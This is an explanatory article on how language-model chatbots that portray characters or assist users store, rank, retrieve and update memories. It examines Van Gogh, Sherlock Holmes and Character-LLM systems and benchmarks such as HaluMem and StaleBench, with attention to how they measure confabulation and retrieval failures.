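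The two sentences also leave out the summer, the isolation and Arles, although other parts of the scene record the time and place.

The original in this example is much shorter than a real 3,000-character piece, so it is probably condensed, and the full passage may support more of the voiceover. The thesis prints the whole scene but not the passage it was based on. In the longer voiceover, Theo is quoted complaining that collectors want perfection, and Vincent replies that he can't help working fast. A reader can't tell from the scene alone which of these lines come from a letter and which the model made up.

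In the scene, set in 1888, Van Gogh refers to his "short and blazing career as an artist". The phrase reads like hindsight, since he died in 1890 and could not have known how short his career would be. Peng and colleagues' automatic check looked for this defect.

Van Gogh defended his speed in one of his letters, explaining that he painted canvases quickly, one after another, but calculated them long beforehand. He also asked the recipient not to believe that he would artificially keep himself in a feverish state. The voiceover gives him almost the opposite reason, a fervour he can't resist. This invented motive conflicts with his own explanation, though it may look harmless because it changes no date or place.

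### Labels and search summaries

Next, GPT-4 Turbo, acting as an expert biographer, fills in a form for each scene. It records the place, the date, the people present or mentioned, and Van Gogh's emotions in single words. It also gives the scene a relevance score from 1 to 10 and writes a sentence of context and a short comment.

The emotions then become numbers. A model gives each emotion word a *valence* between −1 (unpleasant) and 1 (pleasant) and an *arousal*, or intensity, on the same scale. The software averages the values for each memory. If a memory has n emotions with valences v₁ to vₙ, its valence is

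v = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

The average can be misleading because a single number can't represent both how an event felt and how it felt to remember it. When a user asked about the happiest time of Van Gogh's life, the chatbot retrieved a memory of a family Christmas in 1874 with a low valence. The Christmas was happy, but Van Gogh was sad as he looked back on it with nostalgia.

The biographer model receives only the screenplay, so it treats anything the screenwriter model invented as evidence. Its comment on the Arles scene discusses the public's view of Van Gogh as a madman and his rebellion against what collectors wanted. If the screenwriter model had made up either of these, the biographer model would have presented it as expert opinion.

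Finally, the software combines the context sentence, date, place and names into a summary and computes its embedding. Users tend to ask about people, events and periods, so a plain summary is easier to match than a voiceover full of metaphors. When a summary matches, the software fetches the corresponding voiceover and labels. It puts up to three memories in the prompt.

All the slow work happens once, before anyone talks to the chatbot. Assembling a prompt during a conversation takes about half a second, and the prompt and reply together are limited to 2,000 tokens. Arias Gonzalez and DiPaola wanted a system that could run in museums and classrooms on modest hardware.

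#### Fourteen impossible dates

A manual review found 14 memories dated outside Van Gogh's lifetime, including some in 2010. The researchers corrected them and suggest that this count implies an error rate below 1%. But the review counted only impossible dates, so it would miss a memory from 1882 that was misdated to 1885.

Their sample conversation shows what such an error might look like. Asked whether he ever fought with his brother, the chatbot says that Theo sent him a scolding letter in December 1881 and called him a coward. Arias Gonzalez prints a stored memory with the same letter, insult and remark that Theo's words cut deep, but it is dated 15 June 1882.

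Neither date matches the surviving correspondence. Theo van Gogh wrote to Vincent on 5 January 1882, reproaching him for how he had treated their father. Vincent had left his parents' home at Christmas after a disagreement with his father, according to the editors' notes to his letters. If this is the letter in question, the answer is off by days or weeks and the stored memory by five months. The insult may come from a different exchange. The Van Gogh Museum's *To Theo van Gogh* reproduces a letter in which Vincent concludes that Theo thinks he is a coward and blames him for making things difficult for their father.

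The memory's date may be when Van Gogh looks back on the quarrel, and the chatbot may have taken "December 1881" from another memory. Someone can investigate this, because each memory's identifier shows which chapter and piece of the biography, or which letter, it came from. But the identifier covers the whole memory, so it doesn't show which sentences of the voiceover the document supports.

### How the chatbot scored

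In their first version, Arias Gonzalez and DiPaola compared four set-ups of GPT-3.5 by asking each why Van Gogh cut his ear. Without retrieval, the answer described anguish and despair but no events. They found the answer from ordinary RAG lacking in depth. With the rewritten memories, the chatbot described wrapping up the severed flesh and looking for Gauguin. When they added a more complex ranking and the emotion scores, it mentioned the brothel where he left the flesh. These were excerpts from single answers, and the researchers didn't score them.

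The later tests used more questions. For the first of these, GPT-4 wrote 30 questions about Van Gogh's life and the researchers added three. GPT-4 also judged the answers, choosing the better of two or declaring a tie. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because language models used as judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first.

On GPT-4, the full system beat a plain character description without retrieval by 23 to 4, with 6 ties. It also beat a version without the emotion scores and other labels by 13 to 3, with 17 ties. The comparison with ordinary RAG was much closer:

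| Model writing the answers | Rewritten memories win | Ordinary RAG wins | Ties | Faithfulness, rewritten memories | Faithfulness, ordinary RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6 | 6 | 21 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15 | 8 | 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| GPT-3 (Davinci-002) | 15 | 6 | 12 | 0.36 | 0.19 |

The wins on the weaker models are only suggestive. If the two systems were equally good, chance would produce a gap as large as 15 to 8 in about one test in five, and one as large as 15 to 6 in about one in thirteen. The ties are also hard to interpret. The instructions allowed the judge to declare a tie only if "absolutely necessary", yet it apparently declared 21 on GPT-4. Only verdicts that stayed the same in both orders were supposed to count, but every comparison still adds up to 33, so the researchers may have counted the inconsistent verdicts as ties.

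They attribute the tie on GPT-4 to the model's extensive knowledge of Van Gogh, which lets it answer well even from disorganised passages. If they are right, the result may not hold for less famous people, a question Arias Gonzalez leaves open.

The faithfulness scores come from a separate set of 60 questions. They are higher for the rewritten memories on all three models, but GPT-4's score of 0.73 means that the retrieved memories did not support roughly a quarter of the claims in its answers.

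The researchers also searched about 200 conversations for phrases in which the chatbot referred to itself as "he" or "Van Gogh" and found none. In the thesis, ordinary RAG's test answers also contained no such slips on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, though they contained six on GPT-3. In another test, the researchers' chatbot said it had no memory of a date on which nothing notable happened, but they didn't repeat this systematically with other dates.

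All three models are now several generations old. The finished system also ran on a laptop with Qwen 2.5 14B, a small open model, with a delay of about three seconds. Arias Gonzalez and DiPaola describe its answers as natural and factually grounded but give no scores. In the pairwise test, the advantage over ordinary RAG already disappeared on the strongest model, so better models may gain little from rewriting documents as first-person memories when the person is famous.

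### What faithfulness can't detect

To compute faithfulness, one model call splits an answer into separate statements and another decides whether the retrieved text supports each of them. The score is

F = supported statements / all statements

Ordinary RAG retrieves a passage from the biography or a letter, while the Van Gogh system retrieves a memory that a model has already rewritten. The two faithfulness columns in the table therefore compare answers with different kinds of text.

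Suppose both systems give the same answer about Theo's advice: he asked me to slow down, I couldn't, and my passion for painting kept me alive. The original passage supports only the first of these statements, so F = 1/3. The voiceover supports all three, so F = 1. The answer is no more accurate in the second case, but its score is three times as high because the memory contains the same inventions.

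A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Let s be the share of the statements taken from the rewritten memories that the original documents also support. About 0.73 × s of the statements in GPT-4's answers would then go back to the documents. For ordinary RAG the figure is 0.58, since the model receives the documents themselves. The rewritten memories therefore come out ahead only if

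s > 0.58 / 0.73 ≈ 0.79

The threshold is 0.87 for GPT-3.5 and 0.53 for GPT-3. The calculation ignores statements that are true even though the retrieved text doesn't support them, but it shows that the missing measurement is s, which neither the thesis nor the 2025 paper reports. In the example about Theo, three of the five fragments were supported or reworded, which would give 0.6, but a single condensed example is weak evidence about 1,774 memories.

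Arias Gonzalez and DiPaola acknowledge that faithfulness doesn't show whether the retrieved memories are factually correct. The pairwise test doesn't show this either, because the judge is told to punish made-up content harshly only when it knows "for a fact" that the content is made up. GPT-4 may be able to check when Van Gogh moved to Arles, but not what he thought on a particular evening unless he wrote it down. If the chatbot portrayed someone's grandmother, GPT-4 could check almost nothing.

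Even a memory that matches the documents could still be inaccurate. Arias Gonzalez notes that the biography may contain exaggerations and errors, and a letter gives only the writer's side of a quarrel. But the documents are at least evidence about the life, and anything the model adds when it rewrites them as memories is a guess.

### Extracting short facts instead

A developer can make invented details less likely by storing plain facts. Landwehr, Varis Doggett and Weber (2023), in *Memories for Virtual AI Characters*, split a text into pieces and had GPT-3.5 list the important facts in each one. The model also received a summary of the earlier pieces so that it could follow references to them. Another step replaced pronouns with names so that each fact made sense by itself. For example, "She was born on July 17th" became "Amina was born on July 17th", which the software stored as a separate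 memory.

A short fact takes up less of the prompt than a page of prose, and a person can quickly check it against the source. The character gets its voice from a 500-word description in the prompt, so the memories don't have to supply it.

The extraction still makes mistakes. Landwehr and colleagues report that it gave the partner of one character a surname that appeared nowhere in the source. Some of their printed memories of Sherlock Holmes show other problems:

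- One says that Conan Doyle observes the dress and physical condition of "his clients and suspects". This is plainly Holmes's method, so the model seems to have credited it to the author, perhaps while replacing a pronoun.
- Another says that this section of the text doesn't specify Holmes's personality and habits, which is a comment on the document and not a memory at all.
- Four entries, three of them identical word for word, say that Guinness World Records recognises Holmes as the most portrayed human literary character.

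The facts about Holmes evidently came from an encyclopaedia-style article about him as a fictional detective. When a user asked what he did for a living, the software retrieved 33 memories, many of them about adaptations, scholarship and copyright. A rewriting step like the one used for Van Gogh would have removed this outside perspective, but it would also have added more invented details.

#### A character the model knew and one it didn't

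Landwehr and colleagues tested their system with Holmes, who appeared in GPT-3.5's training data, and Amina Osei, an invented scientist from Ghana. They chatted with both characters about topics that the memories covered and topics that they didn't. GPT-4 then extracted claims from the replies and compared each one with the retrieved memories and the character description. The researchers removed claims that needed no checking, such as "It is nice to meet you."

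They had also told the characters to cite a memory for every sentence, so GPT-4 checked each claim a second time against the cited memories alone.

| | Sherlock Holmes | Amina Osei |
|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | 171 | 219 |
| Fully supported by memories or description | 133 (78%) | 195 (89%) |
| Partially supported | 24 (14%) | 12 (5%) |
| Not supported | 13 (8%) | 12 (5%) |
| Contradicted | 1 (1%) | 0 |
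| Fully supported by the cited memories alone | 85 (50%) | 150 (68%) |
| Not supported by the cited memories | 51 (30%) | 38 (17%) |

The replies kept closer to the record for the unknown character than for Holmes. Landwehr and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 relied on information about Holmes from its training data and then attached citations that didn't fit. In one greeting, Holmes introduces himself as a cryptanalyst and cites eight memories as support.

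The result fits the explanation for GPT-4's draw in the Van Gogh test, but two characters are too few to confirm it. Holmes's memories were also repetitive and often irrelevant, which alone could have caused some of the bad citations.

If Holmes makes a claim that his memory store doesn't support, it may still be correct, because the detail may come from a Conan Doyle story. But Osei exists only in the text her creators gave the system, so an unsupported claim about her life is a confabulation.

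The check has the same weakness as the Van Gogh faithfulness score. It compares replies with stored memories, so it would count the partner's invented surname as fully supported. The same method could instead compare the memories with the source text. Landwehr and colleagues' evaluation cost about 11 cents per claim at 2023 prices. If each of the 1,774 Van Gogh memories contained ten checkable claims, testing them all against the original passages would have cost about $2,000. A developer would only have to do this once, and although the checking model would make errors, the results would give an estimate of how much invented material the rewriting had added.

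### Training the memories into the model

In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) wrote experiences for nine characters, including Beethoven, Cleopatra, Socrates and Lord Voldemort, and trained a separate model on each character's experiences. The training changed each model's parameters, so the software didn't need a memory store or have to retrieve memories during a conversation.

The experiences started from Wikipedia pages. GPT-3.5 was given a section about one period of a character's life and asked to imagine 20 scenes based on it. It then expanded each scene into a script with dialogue and the main character's private thoughts. The Van Gogh screenwriter's prompt repeats several of the instructions almost word for word, including the reminder that this is just a story.

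Each character had between 1,400 and 2,200 scenes, totalling about 750,000 words on average. An encyclopaedia article is far shorter, so GPT-3.5 had to supply most of the detail. The Van Gogh system wrote one scene for every three paragraphs of a long biography and needed much less added detail. Shao and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their sources and recommend using biographies and interviews in future work.

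#### Teaching a character what it doesn't know

A model trained on the internet contains information that its character shouldn't know. Shao and colleagues addressed this with *protective scenes*, in which another person tries to lure the character into talking about something outside its life or era, and the character reacts with confusion or irritation. Fewer than 100 scenes per character were enough to make a visible difference. When asked how to write a sorting program in Python, the Beethoven model without protective scenes explained how the algorithm divides a list, while the version with them replied that it didn't understand the question.

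When a retrieval system like the Van Gogh chatbot finds nothing relevant in its store, it can say so. The trained Beethoven has instead learned from example scenes which kinds of question it should fail to understand, such as those about computers. The scenes don't show it which details of Beethoven's own life it has no evidence for.

#### The interviews

Shao and colleagues asked the characters more than 1,300 interview questions and had GPT-3.5 rate the answers from 1 to 7 on memory, values, personality, avoidance of out-of-character knowledge, and stability over long conversations. Their models, built on the small open model LLaMA 7B, scored better than two other chatbots of the same size on everything except values, and about as well as the much larger ChatGPT. However, GPT-3.5 had also written the training scenes, so it may have given higher ratings to answers that resembled its own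 writing.

These ratings can miss factual errors, as one of the published answers shows. Asked about his parents, the trained Beethoven says that his mother helped him during his early years in Vienna, where she worked as a seamstress. Beethoven's mother died in Bonn in 1787, five years before he settled in Vienna. The trained Beethoven also says that his father beat him for mistakes and ridiculed his ambitions. Shao and colleagues present the answer as closer to an actual person's than ChatGPT's, which followed Wikipedia almost word for word.

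The seamstress may come from one of the 1,600 training scenes, or the model may have made her up during the interview. Even finding her in the scenes wouldn't prove that the answer came from there, because a trained model keeps no record of which scene it drew on. To correct the error, a developer would have to change the scenes and train the model again, whereas in a memory store they could find the false memory and delete it.

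## Choosing which memories reach the model

A stored memory affects an answer only if the software puts it in the prompt. The Van Gogh chatbot has 1,774 memories and sends the model at most three at a time, so an accurate memory that ranks fourth has no effect on the answer. Developers have tried several ways of ranking memories, and tests from 2025 and 2026 show how often the right one is still left out.

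### Similarity, recency and importance

Most systems start with cosine similarity, which measures only how close a memory is in meaning to the question. A memory from this morning and an identical one from last year get the same score, and a trip to the grocery store can outrank a wedding if the question mentions shopping.

Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, added two more factors for the 25 characters of a simulated town called Smallville:

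score = recency + importance + relevance

- Recency starts at 1 and falls by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the software last retrieved the memory.
- Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that a language model gives when the software stores the memory. Cleaning a room gets a 2, and asking a crush out on a date gets an 8.
- Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory and the current situation.

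Before adding the three values, the software rescales each so that the lowest in the store becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This makes recency count for more than its slow decay suggests. After 48 hours without use, a memory's raw recency is still 0.995⁴⁸ ≈ 0.79. But if that is the lowest recency in the store, rescaling turns it into 0, which lowers the memory's total score as much as being the least relevant would.

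According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memory systems still use this scheme. *Learning What to Remember* (2026) criticises its fixed, hand-set weights and proposes learning them from how well the system performs its task. In their own evaluation, Park and colleagues had people rate the characters' answers with whole types of memory switched off, but they didn't compare the three-part score with cosine similarity alone.

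### Forgetting curves

Landwehr and colleagues search the memories from each source text separately, pool the results and rank them again. Their score multiplies a weighted sum by *retention*, R, which represents how much of the memory the character still has:

score = R × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ)

R = exp(−d·t / S)

Each x is a factor such as similarity, and each w is its weight. The variable t is the time since the last access, S is the memory's stability, and d sets how forgetful the character is in general. The curve is adapted from one that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published in 1885.

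For example, suppose d = 1, time is in days, and the weights are 0.7 for similarity and 0.3 for importance. Both memories have a stability of 10.

| | Similarity | Importance | Days since last access | Weighted sum | Retention | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory A | 0.70 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Memory B | 0.85 | 0.9 | 20 | 0.865 | 0.135 | 0.12 |

Memory B is more relevant and more important than A, but it scores lower because the character hasn't used it for 20 days. If the developer raises its stability to 1,000, its retention becomes 0.98 and its score 0.85, well above A's. A stability of about 24 would be enough for B to score higher than A.

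Park and colleagues add a memory's scores together, so age can lower the total by at most one point out of three. Landwehr and colleagues multiply the scores instead, because they didn't want a character to recall a forgotten memory, however relevant.

Their formula also has a feedback effect, because each time the software retrieves a memory, it resets t to zero and multiplies S by a boost factor. If the software retrieves A today, A will be stronger tomorrow, while B continues to fade. After a few weeks of conversation about pianos, Bettina could lose access to her childhood memories because nobody had asked about them. Landwehr and colleagues suggest giving core memories a very high stability, which effectively switches forgetting off and would suit an invented childhood.

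Later systems adjust the same curve. In *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026), a memory's stability rises with the logarithm of the number of accesses, so each retrieval adds less than the last. Importance and emotion also raise stability. *FadeMem* (2026) slows the decay for important memories. *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* (2026) decays the importance score itself, halving it about every 29 days. Such settings suit an assistant whose user's plans change monthly better than a character whose past should stay the same.

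### Searching summaries and passing on full memories

The software can search one version of a memory and give the model another. The Van Gogh chatbot, for instance, searches short summaries of its memories but gives the model the full narratives. Arias Gonzalez and DiPaola found that 16–18% of the sentences retrieved by this two-stage method were relevant to the question, compared with 11–13% for ordinary RAG. Most of the retrieved sentences were still irrelevant, perhaps because a narrative contains atmosphere as well as facts.

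A poor summary can make a search fail. By default, the memory system MemoryOS files each conversation under a label that contains only the words "Conversation session on" and the date, so a question about a user's job or family doesn't resemble the label of the conversation that answers it. *MoM* (2026) attributes MemoryOS's score of just 11.2% on LongMemEval, a public test of memory for long chat histories, to these labels.

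The 2024 version of the Van Gogh chatbot chose memories by emotion, place and date as well as by their summaries. It took the best match as an "entry point" and multiplied every other memory's cosine score by two values between 0 and 1. Arias Gonzalez and DiPaola based one value on how close the memory was to the entry point in emotion, and the other on how close it was in place and date. A question about one quarrel would also bring up unhappy memories from the same town and the same weeks. But if the entry point is wrong, this method will favour the wrong memories. It is also a poor fit for questions such as "Did you often quarrel with your brother?", which need memories from different years. The 2025 paper describes ranking by cosine similarity alone.

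### Rewriting the question first

Even a perfect ranking formula can't help if the user's message means little out of context, like "sure" in Microsoft's example or "Who is she?" in one from Landwehr and colleagues. Both groups have a model write the search query from the chat history. If the conversation has been about Bettina's grandmother, the query for "Who is she?" might be "Bettina's grandmother in Norwich".

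Questions that depend on earlier parts of a conversation are common. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses 842 final questions from conversations about documents, and human annotators judged that 260 of them depended on what came before. In *MTRAG-UN* (2026), a harder set, 45.7% of the questions depend on context. Searching with a rewritten question worked better there than searching with the original in every comparison, and the gain was larger for the dependent questions.

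When a model rewrites a question, it may guess wrongly what the user meant. The prompt in *MTRAG* (2025) tells the model to stay as close as possible to the user's wording and not to introduce new terms. *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) joins the original question to its rewrite, which preserves the user's phrasing and adds what was missing. This worked better than using either version alone.

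The Van Gogh chatbot uses its record of the current conversation instead. When an earlier exchange resembles the new question, the software uses that exchange to search the memories again. After a conversation about nature and art, a question about Van Gogh's favourite brush brought up the earlier topic and a related memory of Theo's role in his development as an artist. Arias Gonzalez and DiPaola observed this in trial conversations but didn't measure how often it helped.

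### When the search misses a needed memory

In Smallville, a character called Rajiv had heard that his neighbour Sam was running for mayor, but when Park and colleagues asked him about the election, he said he hadn't been following it closely. Another character, Tom, remembered that he was supposed to discuss the election at Isabella's Valentine's Day party but wasn't sure there was a party. The software had retrieved his plan to discuss the election there, but not his memory of hearing about the party.

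Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, measured how often search fails to retrieve the memories needed to answer a question. It missed 54% of them on LongMemEval and 67% on LoCoMo, both public tests built from long conversations. The figure was 28% for Mem0, a memory system that developers use in products.

On LongMemEval, the correctness score stayed near 0.2 even when the prompt contained some of the needed memories, and rose to 0.73 only when it contained all of them.

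The missing memories were often far down the list, so the software would have to send many more results to include them. In Mem0, their median rank was 139 out of 291. Recovering half of them would mean sending 138 memories with every question, and recovering 90% would take 286. A modern context window has room for all 291 short facts, but if the software sends nearly all of them, it is no longer selecting anything. A similarity threshold can't help either, because it only removes results.

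A system can also easily mistake a memory it never retrieved for a useless one. Some systems delete memories that haven't improved past answers, but a memory can't improve an answer if it never reaches the prompt. Behnam and Wang reserved a few places in the prompt for randomly chosen memories and compared the answers with and without them to estimate which memories were needed. This raised their score for telling needed and unneeded memories apart from 0.54 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They found no way to turn these estimates into a good rule for what to keep, since a memory's usefulness depends on the next question.

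#### Searching for what the answer will need

Some memories are relevant even though they don't resemble the question. *Thinking Ahead* (Chopra, Chintalapudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether to pre-order a new game. The assistant should remember that the user's graphics card overheats, their savings are reserved for a trip, they have course fees coming up, and they promised themselves to finish another game first.

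In one method, a language model writes out possible steps towards the user's goal, such as checking the price and reading reviews. The software searches the stored memories using each step as a query. The model then revises the steps based on the results, and the software searches again.

The researchers tested this on 535 questions chosen for their low similarity to the memories needed to answer them. The new method found 72.3% of those memories, compared with 58% for a search with the question alone and 25.6% for a graph-based version of Mem0. It found all the needed memories for about a third of the questions. On two other benchmarks, it did better than the existing memory systems but found only 28.6% and 22.9%.

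Part of the gain may come from retrieving more facts. The new method fetched about 35 per question on the main test, while the search that used only the question was limited to 20. The new method also took four to five model calls per question, which would noticeably slow down a chat.

### When an outdated memory ranks first

People change jobs and move house, so a store that covers months of conversation will contain several versions of the same fact. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) gives the example of the cyclist Peter Sagan, who rode for Bora-Hansgrohe and later for TotalEnergies. If a user asks which team he rides for now, both memories match the question roughly equally well.

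Murshed tested 468 facts of this kind. Cosine similarity ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the questions and the current one first for 46.4%. Including recency in the score put the current version first for 78.4% of the questions, and moving the newer of the top two results to first place raised this to 92.5%.

Better ranking didn't always produce better answers, though. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model, which received the top five memories each time.

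| Method | Current fact ranked first | Correct answers, no dates in prompt | Correct answers, dates in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 46.4% | 55.8% | 95.9% |
| Newer of the top two first | 92.5% | 32.9% | 95.7% |
| New version replaces the old one in the store | 97.2% | 97.9% | 97.9% |

Moving the current fact to the top made the answers worse because the outdated fact was still in the prompt, and this model seems to give more weight to whatever comes later. When Murshed reversed the order of the same memories, date sorting improved the answers. With another model, GLM-4.6, date sorting raised accuracy slightly, from 61.1% to 67.7%. Adding the year to each memory, which takes only a few characters, solved most of the problem for both models.

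The wording of memories also affects how they rank. When later memories used only a short form of a name, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", cosine similarity ranked the current fact first 11.1% of the time. The question contained the full name, so it matched the oldest memory best. This is a good reason to write full names into every memory, as Landwehr and colleagues did.

#### Removing the old version

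In *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, Deng and Sinchaisri (2026) checked whether prompts contained outdated values. When the software did nothing to handle updates, 70.3% of prompts did. When it searched only the facts it had marked as current, none of 1,200 prompts did. The researchers deliberately updated 80% of the facts in their test, so the problem would be smaller in most real memory stores.

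They also told the model to use the line with the most recent date. This raised correct answers from 62.9% to only 65.4%, compared with 84.2% when the software left out outdated facts. Murshed found that dates in the prompt helped far more, but used larger models and a simpler task.

Filtering works only if the software correctly identifies which memory replaces which. In *TASK Memory* (2026), automatic replacement reduced the share of answers with an outdated value from 54.7% to 10% on one model. But a cruder rule wrongly retired 47% of the memories in a store where every memory concerned the same subject. *Ground Truth First* (2026) describes a system that replaced the memory of a permanent allergy with that of a passing cold because it had filed both under the person's state of health.

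*MoM* waits until a question arrives to decide whether a memory is outdated. If two retrieved memories are similar but have different dates, a model judges whether they give different values for what the user asked about. If they do, the software drops the earlier one from the results.

All of these methods assume that the user wants current information. If a user asks Bettina where she grew up, the newest memory about where she lives is the wrong one. The software therefore needs to identify which period the question is about before filtering by date.

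### When a similar memory passes for the right one

Bettina has tuned dozens of concert grands, and her memories of them probably have similar embeddings. If a user asks about the first piano, the search may return her memory of the fifth, and its score would not reveal the mistake. *MTRAG-UN* reports lower retrieval scores than its predecessor and suggests that near-identical pages about bank accounts and credit cards contributed to the drop.

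Setting a minimum similarity score is little help, since a near match can score as high as the right memory. Comparing the results with each other is more useful. In Deng and Sinchaisri's test, the near matches were facts about other people with the same first name, and 12.1% of the prompts contained one. In most of those prompts, the right fact ranked first and the near match ranked lower. Dropping results that scored well below the best one reduced the share to 0.8%. But when the competing facts had the same wording and arrived on the same day, 9.2% of the prompts still contained a wrong fact.

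Embedding search was no better than keyword search at excluding near matches. Given the same up-to-date facts, embedding search let a near match through in 16.4% of prompts, keyword search in 12.8%, and the two combined in 15.7%.

For Bettina, source labels would be a better way to choose memories. If each memory has a date and a place, the software can sort the memories of concert grands by date and pick the earliest, which it can't do reliably by comparing embeddings.

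### When the store has no answer

A search that returns the top three memories will return three even if none of them is relevant. Deng and Sinchaisri included 60 requests that the store couldn't answer. For all 60, every ranking method without a separate check passed on the requested kind of detail about the wrong person, such as the time of someone else's meeting.

Some systems therefore set a minimum similarity. The 2024 Van Gogh chatbot had one, and Chopra and colleagues required 0.3 for ordinary searches and 0.6 for facts used to clarify a vague question. These thresholds won't necessarily suit other systems, because different embedding models can give different scores to the same pair of texts.

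Deng and Sinchaisri tested a more flexible rule, which passes on memories only if the best one stands out from the rest and shares enough words with the question. With a strict setting on LoCoMo, it returned nothing for 95% of the unanswerable questions, but also for 73.9% of the answerable ones. At these rates, if one question in ten were unanswerable, the rule would be right only about one in eight times that it returned nothing. On their own test, it returned memories for all 60 unanswerable requests.

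A different check caught all 60 and blocked only 0.2% of the answerable requests on the main test. It identified what kind of fact the user wanted and returned nothing unless a retrieved memory contained that kind of fact about the right person. But it relied on a fixed list of six kinds of fact. A developer could write such a list for an assistant that manages appointments, but would struggle to write one that covers every question a user might ask about Bettina's life.

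The model can also judge whether the memories are relevant, if its instructions allow it to say "I don't remember". Landwehr and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to answer normally if they were and otherwise to act clueless. This was unreliable, and the characters sometimes made up an answer. They proposed moving the decision to a separate step before the reply but hadn't built it. Deng and Sinchaisri later tested how well a model could judge whether to answer, and it identified only two-thirds of the unanswerable requests.

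A chatbot may say it doesn't remember something that is still in its memory store. Rajiv's store contained the news about Sam even though his answer about the election sounded like an honest admission that he didn't remember. Before accepting such an answer, a developer could have the software search again with a reworded question. This would delay only the answers to questions for which the first search found nothing.

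## Saving and updating memories during conversation

A developer can write Bettina's memories before anyone talks to her, but an assistant learns about its user from the conversation, so the software has to save facts as the chat goes on. If it misses a fact or records it wrongly, no search will find the right version later.

### From a message to a stored memory

Saving usually takes three steps. A language model reads the latest messages and extracts the facts worth keeping. The software then looks for similar memories in the store. Finally, a model decides whether to add the new fact, change or delete an old one, or leave the store unchanged.

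Suppose a user says in January that they live in Leeds, and the software saves "User lives in Leeds". In June they write, "I moved from Leeds to York in May." A good extraction replaces "I" with "the user" and adds the year. The software then compares the new memory with the stored ones, finds the January memory, and changes it to the past tense. When the user asks for a dentist near home seven weeks later, the chatbot can use these memories to search in York.

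| What happens in June | What the store contains afterwards | Where the assistant looks for a dentist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct extraction and update | User has lived in York since May 2026; user lived in Leeds before that | York |
| Wrong extraction | User lives in Leeds; user moved from York to Leeds in May 2026 | Leeds |
| Correct extraction, failed update | User lives in Leeds; user lives in York | Either city, depending on which memory ranks higher and how the model uses it |
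| No extraction | User lives in Leeds | Leeds |

The reversed move is the hardest error to catch. It agrees with the January memory, so a check for contradictions doesn't flag it. An answer about Leeds would also be faithful to the retrieved memories but inaccurate.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *HaluMem*, write the whole process as

M = U(E(D)),  y = A(R(M, q), q)

Here D is the dialogue, E extracts facts from it, and U uses those facts to update the store, producing the memories M. When a user asks a question q, R retrieves memories and A produces the answer y. Every later step depends on E. A tester who looks only at y can't tell whether a wrong answer comes from extraction, updating, retrieval or the model that wrote it.

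Many systems extract facts in a single pass, which works badly when a message is incomplete. In *MemReader*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to choose whether to save a fact, search the store, hold the information back for now, or ignore it. If the user writes "We've finally moved!", MemReader can wait for a later message that names York. If they write "She's moving in too", it can search the store to find out who "she" is. During training, the researchers penalised wrongly saved memories most heavily. They also limited how long the model could reason before acting, because long reasoning led it to elaborate on guesses and save unsupported details.

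### HaluMem: testing each step separately

Chen and colleagues built their test around 20 invented users. A program drafted each user's profile from a public collection of personas, and GPT-4o checked and refined it. The researchers then planned career events for each user, with changes in job, health and relationships, and separate changes in tastes such as food and music. They turned this plan into a dated sequence of events covering 10 to 20 years, and then into summaries of chat sessions, each with a list of facts the system should remember. Finally, they produced the full conversations and then the test questions.

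The conversations also contain 2,648 traps, in which the assistant mentions a false but plausible memory that the user doesn't confirm. A good system should not save these memories.

The medium version has 30,073 exchanges, about 160,000 tokens per user, 14,948 listed memories and 3,467 questions. The long version has the same memories and questions, but the researchers padded each user's history to about a million tokens with unrelated factual questions and maths problems. Eight people checked 700 sessions from the medium version and judged 95.7% of the items correct.

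The test has three tasks:

- **Extraction.** After each session, the researchers compare the memories that the system saved with the list.
- **Updating.** For each fact that changed, they retrieve the ten most relevant memories and check whether the system recorded the change.
- **Question answering.** GPT-4o answers each question using 20 retrieved memories.

GPT-4o also did the scoring. The table shows results for the medium version, then the long one. Zep has no extraction scores because its software doesn't let testers list all the memories from a session.

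| System | Listed facts saved | False statements ignored | Updates correct | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% / 81.9% | 44.9% / 28.9% | 62.1% / 65.3% | 67.2% / 64.4% |
| Zep | – | – | 47.3% / 37.4% | 55.5% / 50.2% |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3% / 2.2% | 55.7% / 88.4% | 24.5% / 1.5% | 54.7% / 32.4% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% / 53.0% | 51.8% / 36.9% | 16.4% / 17.0% | 54.1% / 53.8% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% / 3.2% | 56.8% / 87.7% | 25.5% / 1.5% | 53.0% / 28.1% |
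| Memobase | 14.6% / 6.2% | 80.8% / 85.4% | 5.2% / 4.1% | 35.3% / 33.6% |

MemOS did best on most measures, though some of the researchers work for MemTensor, which makes it. But MemOS saved more than half of the assistant's false statements on the medium version and 71% on the long one. Memobase did not save most of the false statements, but also missed most of the facts it should have saved.

Failed updates were nearly always omissions. Mem0 missed 74% of the changes in the medium version and recorded fewer than 1% wrongly. Chen and colleagues explain that a system can't update a memory it never saved, so there were few changes it could have recorded wrongly.

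#### Do early errors carry through to the answers?

Chen and colleagues conclude that errors in extracting and updating memories cause errors in the answers. Their main evidence is that the systems that saved and updated the most facts also answered the most questions correctly. This is weak evidence on its own, because the systems also differ in how they search.

Mem0's two results are better evidence. With the padding, the share of facts it saved fell from 42.9% to 3.2%, and its correct answers fell from 53.0% to 28.1%, even though the questions, search method and answering model stayed the same. The mix of questions may help explain why it still got 28.1% right with so few of the listed facts saved. About a quarter of the questions ask about details the user never mentioned, and the right response to those is to say that the information is missing.

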